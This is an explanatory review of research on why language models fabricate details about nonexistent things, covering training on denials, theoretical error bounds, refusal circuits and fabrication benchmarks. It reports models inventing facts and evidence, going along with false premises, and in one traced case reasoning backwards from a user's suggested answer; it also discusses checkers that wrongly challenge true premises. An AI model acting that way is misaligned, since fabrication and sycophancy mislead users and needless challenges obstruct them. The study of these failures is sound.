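A more familiar label might work better than a bare warning. In an informal test on one claim, an experimenter found that models mostly ignored "The document below is false". They believed the claim much less when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who called it false. A critic pointed out that a test on one claim can't show whether a model has learned to use the label or just to disbelieve that claim. The experimenter agreed, and reported that any mention of athletics or medals in the label seemed to make a large difference. The labels may therefore have worked because they mentioned the claim's subject, not because of the speaker's authority. Slocum and colleagues had found that authority hardly mattered in their documents, since belief stayed about the same whether the people and institutions in them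 were famous, invented or missing.

Models might need many examples to learn what a label means. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many false facts, where each document starts with a tag containing its fact. The more facts the training covered, the more readily the model believed a new fact placed in its prompt. Training on many examples might also make warnings effective, but when Mayne and colleagues tried this on a small scale, the results were mixed to negative.

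Penman changed the training process instead of the text. A separate module, called Goggles, modifies each update to the model's parameters so that the model learns the story as fiction. Models trained this way identified the stories as fictional about 91% of the time. Building the module took about 190 hours of GPU time for one kind of label on one model. A simpler method, *in-context distillation*, did as well or better on the two stories where Penman tried it. A copy of the model answers questions about the story with the warning in its prompt, and the model being trained learns to match those answers while also training on the documents. This method uses models' ability to understand warnings in a prompt. Penman tested both methods only with adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model.

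### Why written denials are scarce

Models learn best when the denial is in the same sentence as the claim, but existing text contains few such denials. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) cites 2020 work by Hossain and colleagues as evidence that text collected from the web under-represents negation. For example, people who write about a town's festivals seldom list festivals the town doesn't hold.

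Knowledge bases, which store facts in a structured form for software to look up, have the same gap. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains that nobody can store every true negative statement because the number of them is vast and possibly infinite. Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, lets editors record that a property has no value, for example that Angela Merkel has no children. In August 2021 it held about 135,000 such entries. More than half concerned two properties, the country of a geographic feature (nearly all of these features were in Antarctica) and the work that a book or film follows.

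A developer therefore has to choose which negatives are worth writing down. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) selects them by comparing an entity with similar ones. For the physicist Stephen Hawking, the method gathers other people with the same occupations, lists the knowledge base's statements about them, and removes those that it also contains about Hawking. It then ranks the remaining statements by how informative their negations would be. One result is that Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. Such negatives suit training against fabrication because they contradict what a reader or a model would predict from similar cases.

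The method relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from the knowledge base as false, so it produces false denials when the knowledge base is incomplete. Human raters judged 63% of a sample of 1,000 statements correct and 31% incorrect, mostly for this reason. If a developer trained a model on the whole list, nearly a third of the denials would be false.

A stricter rule keeps a negative statement only if the knowledge base records some other value for the same property. For example, it keeps "Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize" only if the knowledge base lists another award for him. On a sample of 200 statements about people, this raised accuracy from 57% to 84%. But the rule can't produce statements such as "never married", where the property has no value at all, and these are the closest to claims that something does not exist.

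True negative statements can also become false later. One of the paper's examples was that Tom Cruise had not won an Oscar, but he received an honorary one in November 2025.

### Writing training documents that deny a claim

Developers who have a collection of false stories should rewrite them rather than label them as false. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared the effects of training on false and rewritten texts. It used Facebook posts claiming that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the same posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. The numbers are small, but rewritten posts appear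 to do little harm.

Rewriting the texts before training is also better than correcting the model afterwards. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities, then had them answer yes-or-no questions that determined a choice in a guessing game. Later training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but not the choices that depended on them.

For the Tarnholt Kite Festival, each document should say "Tarnholt has never held a kite festival" in the sentence that mentions the festival, rather than describe the festival's first year under a warning that the description is false. Giving the true version is harder here than for an Olympic race, because a festival that never existed has no real winner or date to replace the false one. The document can still explain why the claim is false, for example that somebody made up both the town and the festival.

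As a further precaution, a developer using question-and-answer examples can put the false claim in the user's message and exclude that message from the loss, so that training never rewards the model for producing the claim. In a short follow-up experiment, Mayne and colleagues did this with a paragraph describing the claim and trained the model to reply with the usual document. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though the reply still contained the whole false story.

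The training set should cover many claims and describe real festivals in similar wording. Otherwise, the model may learn to deny only a few particular events, or to deny festivals in general. After training, the developer should test the model with both open questions and blanks to fill in, since the Holloway model failed only on the blanks. The developer should also ask about real and invented names that appeared in none of the documents, and compare the answers with those from before training. If the model now accepts unfamiliar invented names as real more often, the documents have made fabrication more likely overall, even if the model denies every claim they covered.

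## Why models supply an answer instead of denying the premise

A model can give a year for the first Tarnholt Kite Festival, an invented event, even if its training data contained nothing false. Researchers have traced fabrications to the statistics of pretraining, a mechanism that recognizes names, the kind of fact a question asks for, and a tendency to go along with whatever the question assumes. The statistical argument is a theorem, but it applies less directly to invented names than it first appears to. The tendency to go along with the question is the least understood of the four.

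### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on the errors of a pretrained model. They count any plausible falsehood as a "hallucination", including false denials as well as fabrications. They reason that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them, because anyone with a model that produced only valid answers could use it as a classifier, accepting the answers to which it gives a high probability. If valid answers are hard to recognize, the model must sometimes produce errors.

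To make this exact, divide all the plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training data follows a probability distribution $p$ and contains only valid texts. The model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$. The classifier accepts a text if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Its test consists half of texts from the training distribution and half of errors picked uniformly at random, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The two error rates satisfy

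$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has many wrong answers for each right one, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability that the classifier accepts a text the model produces and the probability that it accepts a training text.

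The proof starts from the fact that twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of training text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model produces one of them. The share of training text rejected is within $\delta$ of the probability that the model produces a rejected text. Rejected texts include both errors and valid texts, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these up gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$, which is the same bound.

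If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model with no information about that person can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. With $\delta = 0$, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is barely higher.

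A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows this because $\delta$ would be close to 1 if the training text hardly ever contained that reply. But if $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by some common factor would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to push $\delta$ toward zero.

The bound therefore applies mainly to base models. Kalai and colleagues cite calibration charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

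### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that recurring patterns such as grammar do not cause unavoidable errors. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from a text that states it. The number of errors then depends on how many such facts are missing from the training data, and nobody can count those directly.

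Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. It is approximately the share of observations in the sample that are of things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were each the only recorded member of its species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions. Their *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. If the answers are random and independent of one another, then with a probability of at least 99%,

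$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With a hundred million examples, the correction terms lower the guaranteed figure to 18%. With ten thousand, they make the guarantee worthless.

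The model may have memorized the facts that appeared once in its training data, so its errors need not be about those facts. The number of such facts matters because it indicates how many other facts never appeared.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its false statements, so the trade-off with $\delta$ also appears in practice.

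The argument still depends on its assumptions. It began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which treated every statement missing from the data as about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, one form of this bound gives no information once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of plausible unseen statements. Real facts also have more structure than the theorem assumes. For example, a surname is a clue to a person's nationality, so a model can often guess better than chance.

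### What the bound implies for invented names

The singleton theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", but no year is correct for the first Tarnholt Kite Festival. The general bound can cover such a question, since "There is no such festival" can count as valid and every year as an error. But both results concern average error on questions from the same distribution as the training data, and people seldom write about newly invented festivals. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a separate source of error and give no formula for it. In ordinary text, an answer to "What year did the first festival take place?" nearly always contains a year, so a base model will probably produce one. This inference about how training generalizes is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

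The bound also applies to denials. "There is no such festival" is an error if a village's festival is real, and a model with no information about the village can't tell whether it is. "I don't know" is a valid response whether or not the festival exists.

A model could avoid both fabrications and false denials if it had memorized every real name and treated all others as invented. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory prevents this. They assume a closed world in which the training data contains every true fact. The model has to store $n$ facts, which are rare among all plausible statements, and give each statement a confidence score. The least memory it needs is about

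$$n \cdot \text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \text{ bits}$$

where $\mu_K$ is the distribution of scores for facts, $\mu_N$ is the distribution for falsehoods, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are.

For a model that accepts every real name and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of invented ones, the formula gives $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per real name. That is 6.6 bits if the model accepts 1% of invented names and 10 bits if it accepts 0.1%, and the number grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. A model restricted to 6.6 bits could accept only 0.1% of invented names, but it would have to reject about a quarter of the real ones.

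A model with limited memory minimizes the usual training loss by giving some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts, not by being mildly unsure of everything. It would then be unable to distinguish a few invented names from real ones. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in pretrained models finetuned on book identification numbers. The theory is idealized and covers only facts with no pattern. It also suggests that search helps because a model that can look names up doesn't have to store them.

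### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

After finetuning, chat models often decline to answer questions about unknown people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It uses circuit tracing, which breaks a model's internal state into *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The method then maps which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces a reply.

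Without the conversation format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When it was prompted as an assistant, its output was an apology that it could not find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. The conversation format activates these features, so the model refuses by default. When the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress this default and the model answers.

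Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

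Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Since the features came from base models, finetuning probably connected an existing recognition signal to refusal.

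This signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about something, not whether the thing exists. The unknown players came from Wikidata, so they were real people the model knew too little about. An active unknown-entity feature would therefore justify "I don't know" but not "There is no such player". The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't distinguish the two replies either, because they are active both when the assistant questions a premise and when it lacks information.

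### How a half-familiar name could trigger the switch

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked about the less famous Josh Batson, it declined. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal, even though the model did not know an answer.

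A false premise about a real subject could have the same effect. "In what year did Stephen Hawking win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" names a famous person and a famous prize, and a model can recognize both without checking whether Hawking won it. A made-up festival in Paris may be more likely to get a fabricated date than one in Tarnholt. These predictions extrapolate from one traced example. There is some evidence that resembling a familiar name is not enough to have this effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

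Fabrications about familiar subjects seem harder to remove by training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes finetuning a model to refuse 1,000 questions where its errors had little connection to what it knew about the subject. The model then refused only 28% of questions where its errors did draw on such knowledge. After training directly on questions of the second kind, it still refused only 33% of new examples. The paper's explanation is that the model's internal states differ too much from subject to subject for it to learn a common signal. Training data should therefore include false premises about well-known people and places as well as invented names.

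### Why some relations invite guesses

How often a model fabricates an answer also depends on what the question asks about an unfamiliar name. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, built SyntHal, a benchmark with 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. They relate the differences in fabrication rate between relations to *relational linearity*, which is how well one simple rule converts the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer.

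Inside the model, the subject corresponds to a vector $\mathbf s$ and the answer to a vector $\mathbf o$. For each relation, the researchers took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and used three-quarters of them to fit a map $\hat{\mathbf o} = W\mathbf s + \mathbf b$. On the remaining pairs, they measured how much closer in direction the map's output was to the true answer than the subject's own vector was:

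$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\big[\cos(\hat{\mathbf o}, \mathbf o) - \cos(\mathbf s, \mathbf o)\big]$$

A high value means the same rule works for most subjects. In the paper's examples, the value was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

The hypothesis is that such a rule yields a plausible answer for any input, even a landmark that does not exist. When asked about the made-up "Tedoso Hall", a model replied that it was in the United States. Without such a rule, a model that does not remember the particular subject has less to base an answer on, so it is more likely to refuse.

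All four models fabricated answers more often for the more linear relations. The correlation between linearity and fabrication was 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.66 for Gemma-7B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, so linearity accounts for between a third and 70% of the variation between relations. The pattern also held in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

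Lu and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they did not intervene on the supposed mechanism. They fitted the maps on real subjects and did not check whether the same maps operate when a model answers about made-up ones. The association with linearity might instead arise because some relations have fewer possible answers. There are only 88 constellations, for example, which makes a plausible guess easy and might also make the relation easier to fit. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, the association remained positive but was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant under five other controls of this kind. Relations that appear more often in pretraining data could also produce more guesses. A causal test would involve altering the model's internal state along the fitted map and checking whether fabrications changed.

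The absolute fabrication rates depend heavily on the prompt. In the main experiment, models were told to answer in a single short phrase, but most almost stopped fabricating when told to answer only if they knew. SyntHal also doesn't test denials. One of its questions asks for the father of "Emily Brown", and since real people have that name, a reply that no such person exists would be false.

If the mechanism is real, suppressing it could make models less accurate on questions about real subjects. The models answered such questions correctly more often when the relation was more linear, so the same structure may help them produce correct answers.

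### Going along with the question

A question about the Tarnholt Kite Festival takes for granted that the festival exists. Linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. People usually accept presuppositions without comment, which is called *accommodation*. If a colleague says they have to pick up their sister from the station, nobody asks for proof that the sister exists. Accommodation is sensible when most presuppositions are true, and a model trained on human conversation could well learn to do it.

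*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) documents the problem in language models, but a model that fails to correct a presupposition may not know that it is false. Comparing direct questions with loaded ones, as *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) does for politics, can help distinguish ignorance from going along with the premise. If a model answers a direct question by saying that a festival does not exist, but supplies its first year when a question assumes that it does, ignorance alone can't explain the fabrication. Direct questions have a bias of their own, however. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones.

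Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which a model relied on what the user had told it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, in a prompt that said the user had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate this cosine directly, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to match. On a similar problem that required only the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

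A suggested answer differs from a presupposition that something exists, but the contrast between the two problems suggests that a model relies most on the user's words when it can't work out the answer itself. It is in the same position when asked about an obscure festival. Lindsey and colleagues could not show why the model used the hint. They speculate that features for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, may play a part, but their method does not trace how attention heads select information. Unless the two behaviours are shown to share a cause, developers shouldn't assume that training a model to resist wrong hints will also make it question false premises.

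## Testing questions about things that do not exist and questions with no answer

To measure how often a model fabricates, a developer has to find questions that certainly have no answer and decide which replies count as right. Both steps are harder than they look. Researchers have published many such tests since 2018, but some scores depend as much on how people wrote the questions as on what the models can do.

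### Questions that a passage does not answer

Every question in the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had an answer in its accompanying paragraph, so a system could do well by picking out the most relevant phrase. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions. Each had to concern something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A system asked to name the treaty may well reply with the name of the act.

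These rules made the test much harder. The best system scored 15 to 22 points higher when software, rather than crowdworkers, generated the unanswerable questions. About half of the wrong answers to the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions exactly matched the tempting phrase.

The best system of 2018 scored 66.3 out of 100, and people scored 89.5. But a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, only 17.4 points less than the best system, because 49% of the test questions had no answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable by hand and found that seven did have an answer, so even a perfect system would sometimes appear to fabricate answers.

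The right reply to the treaty question is that the paragraph doesn't give the treaty's name, although the treaty has one. A high score on SQuAD 2.0 therefore means that a system notices what a text leaves out. An omission is easier to verify than nonexistence because anyone can read the whole paragraph.

Newer tests apply the same idea to long collections of documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports results on 150 questions about facts in a collection and 150 about facts missing from it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the first kind correctly and fabricated answers to 17.3% of the second. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% correctly and fabricated only 2.1%, while Llama-3.1-70B answered 86.3% correctly and fabricated 38.8%. A developer who tested only how well these models find facts would miss most of the difference between them.

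### Questions that give themselves away

A model may be able to spot an unanswerable question from its style. SelfAware, a benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), contains 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and 2,337 answerable ones from existing question sets. The compilers chose answerable questions that resembled the unanswerable ones, but Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, could still distinguish the two kinds with a simple classifier that used only the words of the questions and no language model. Its AUROC was 0.87, meaning that it ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of five models' internal states reached AUROCs of 0.97–0.99 on the same questions, but much of that could come from the wording.

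The CREPE benchmark avoids most of this problem because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. Wagner's word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on CREPE. The probes fell to about 0.7, and the models' confidence in their own answers was almost useless, at 0.49–0.58. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best.

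Invented names produced a very different result. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and made-up countries, the model's confidence distinguished the real countries from the made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.90. A small model can therefore be less confident about a made-up country and still answer confidently when a question misdescribes something familiar. A test using only invented names would miss that failure.

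### How often premises are false

Most benchmarks of false premises contain a far higher share of them than ordinary conversation does. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false premise in about 13. They then compared methods for catching false premises on four benchmarks, including CREPE. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. When they weighted the results for a 13% share of false premises, the best method was simply to ask the model the question.

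They traced the trade-off to the step in which a model judges whether a premise is true. On one synthetic set, Gemini 3 Flash, without access to documents, rejected 92% of the false premises and accepted 74% of the true ones, which is 83% accuracy if half the premises are false. But if only 13 of 100 questions had a false premise, at the same rates the model would catch 12 of the 13 and wrongly challenge about 23 of the other 87, so roughly two in three of its challenges would be mistaken. On questions about cancer, the model accepted only 33% of the true premises.

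Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a false premise does more than about twice the harm of a mistaken challenge, a checker with the rates from the synthetic set is still better than one that never challenges anything. This could well be true in medicine, where Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common. A benchmark should report the two error rates separately so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

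### Whether reasoning helps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that *reasoning models*, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing that a question has no answer. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Finetuning for reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average. Performance varied widely between datasets, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

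This average comes from only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. The researchers compared each with the ordinary chat model it was built on, which is a good comparison because the underlying network is the same. Both models are old, and the result may not apply to reasoning models trained differently. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstentions.

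The benchmark also covers much more than things that don't exist. Its six categories are:

- questions with no known answer
- false premises
- questions whose answers have changed since training
- matters of opinion
- missing information in the context
- unclear intentions

If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight rather than respond with a denial. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles negative claims.

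The automatic judge adds another complication. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Suppose it is right 88% of the time about abstentions and about answers alike. If a model abstains on a share $t$ of the questions, its measured rate is then

$$0.88\,t + 0.12\,(1-t) = 0.12 + 0.76\,t$$

A model that never abstained would score 12%, and one that always abstained would score 88%. The judge would shrink every difference in score between models by about a quarter.

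In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points in GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5 Mini and models from the Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 families, which seems at first to contradict *AbstentionBench*. But even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article.

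The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Sathyanathan and colleagues counted a reply to a false claim as correct only if it rejected the claim, so "I'm not sure" was an error, though it would have been a success in *AbstentionBench*. Reasoning made the models more decisive, which helps when they should give a firm no and hurts when they should express doubt. Accuracy fell in four of the six models on partly true claims, where the right reply was neutral. Developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about reasoning in the same model, depending on whether they want it to make negative claims or abstain.

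The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims. In 57% of the replies, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In about 12%, it had invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article.

### PhantomBench

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest test of whether models recognize things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen generated its 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names of particular things, mostly events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

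To make a term, their program splits real words and joins the pieces, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other entities, the program finds phrases that recur in many names, such as "Battle for", and attaches a rarer word or phrase from the same category, which gives "Battle for Wagner".

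The program keeps a name only if it appears nowhere in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, academic papers and other text. It searches for the exact name in four capitalization patterns. Two people rated samples of the names it kept against rare real names and found them about equally plausible, though the invented entities were less specific.

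The researchers asked four basic kinds of question about each name, covering whether the thing exists, what the name means, when the thing began or happened, and where. The last three assume that the thing exists. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and the researchers counted all other replies as fabrications. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

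Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set and the rest on smaller subsets. On average, the six fabricated on 16.2% of questions about whether a thing existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. The rates differed widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B fabricating on 7.3% of all questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%.

The table gives results for selected models on subsets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

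| Model | Terms: does it exist? (%) | Terms: what does it mean? (%) | Entities: does it exist? (%) | Entities: what is it? (%) | Entities: where? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 3.9 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
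| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS 20B affirmed the existence of only 2.4% of invented terms, yet it explained what 41% of them meant. It therefore described at least 38.6% of the terms as if they were real despite declining to affirm that they existed, which ignorance alone can't explain. These figures ignore runs that the model never finished, which Jung and Gonen left out.

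The pattern does not hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented entities about as often when asked whether they existed as when asked what they were. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers about invented places less often than it affirmed that they existed. A developer therefore has to measure the gap for each model, and a low score on one kind of question does not guarantee a low score on the others.

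### Size, reasoning and specialised training

In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, while the 8B model explained 26%. A larger model may fabricate more because it has more related knowledge from which to assemble a plausible description, but Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation. The results also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, since the most capable models in PhantomBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, date from 2025.

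Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models fabricated more than the other models, especially when the question presupposed existence. This comparison is weaker than the one in *AbstentionBench* because the models come from different families. But more reasoning helped GPT-OSS 20B, which explained 55% of the invented terms at low effort and 41% at medium effort. Some of that difference might come from unfinished runs, which were common at medium effort.

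Specialised training also had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%). The legal model SaulLM 7B fabricated on 90% of invented legal terms, such as "reversion nullius", compared with 64% for the same Mistral model.

A reply that abstains can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false or made up. For example, a model might correctly decline to describe an invented disease and then suggest a "similar" one that doesn't exist either, and PhantomBench would score that reply as a success.

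### What the fabrication rate leaves out

PhantomBench gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for "There is no such thing". The judge also accepts requests for more context and answers to a different question. Jung and Gonen later sorted the abstentions into five types, none of which was flat denial. In one type, the model declines to give a detail such as a date but still treats the thing as real. A model could therefore achieve a fabrication rate of zero without ever saying that something does not exist.

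"I don't know" may be the better reply for a model that has only its memory to rely on. But a developer who trains a model to make negative claims can't tell from this score whether the training worked.

Jung and Gonen acknowledge that something can exist without appearing in Dolma. The text ends in 2023 and may not mention a small event. Few random recombinations name something real, which makes up for much of this weakness. If one in 100 did, and the search found half of those, only about one in 200 of the remaining names would be real.

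A more serious problem is that readers can work out what some of the medical terms would mean. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list because that exact phrase never appears in Dolma, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, without expressing doubt, may count as fabricating. Asking where and when "Battle for Wagner" took place is a fairer test, because nobody could work out the answer from the words alone.

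The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, and the link was stronger for rare names than for common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real names and 0.322 with those on common ones. Jung and Gonen see this as a benefit, because researchers can use invented names to study how models treat rare ones. But if a model treats rare and invented things alike, training it to say that invented things do not exist could easily teach it to say the same of rare ones.

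### HalluLens

The names in a fixed benchmark eventually leak into training data, where a model can learn that they are fake. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating new names for each evaluation. One part of the test mixes words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce 8,000 new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". A program checks that each name is missing from a database of species or a list of medicines. For the other part, two language models invent businesses, events and products, and a third combines their suggestions. The researchers keep a name only if a web search doesn't find it.

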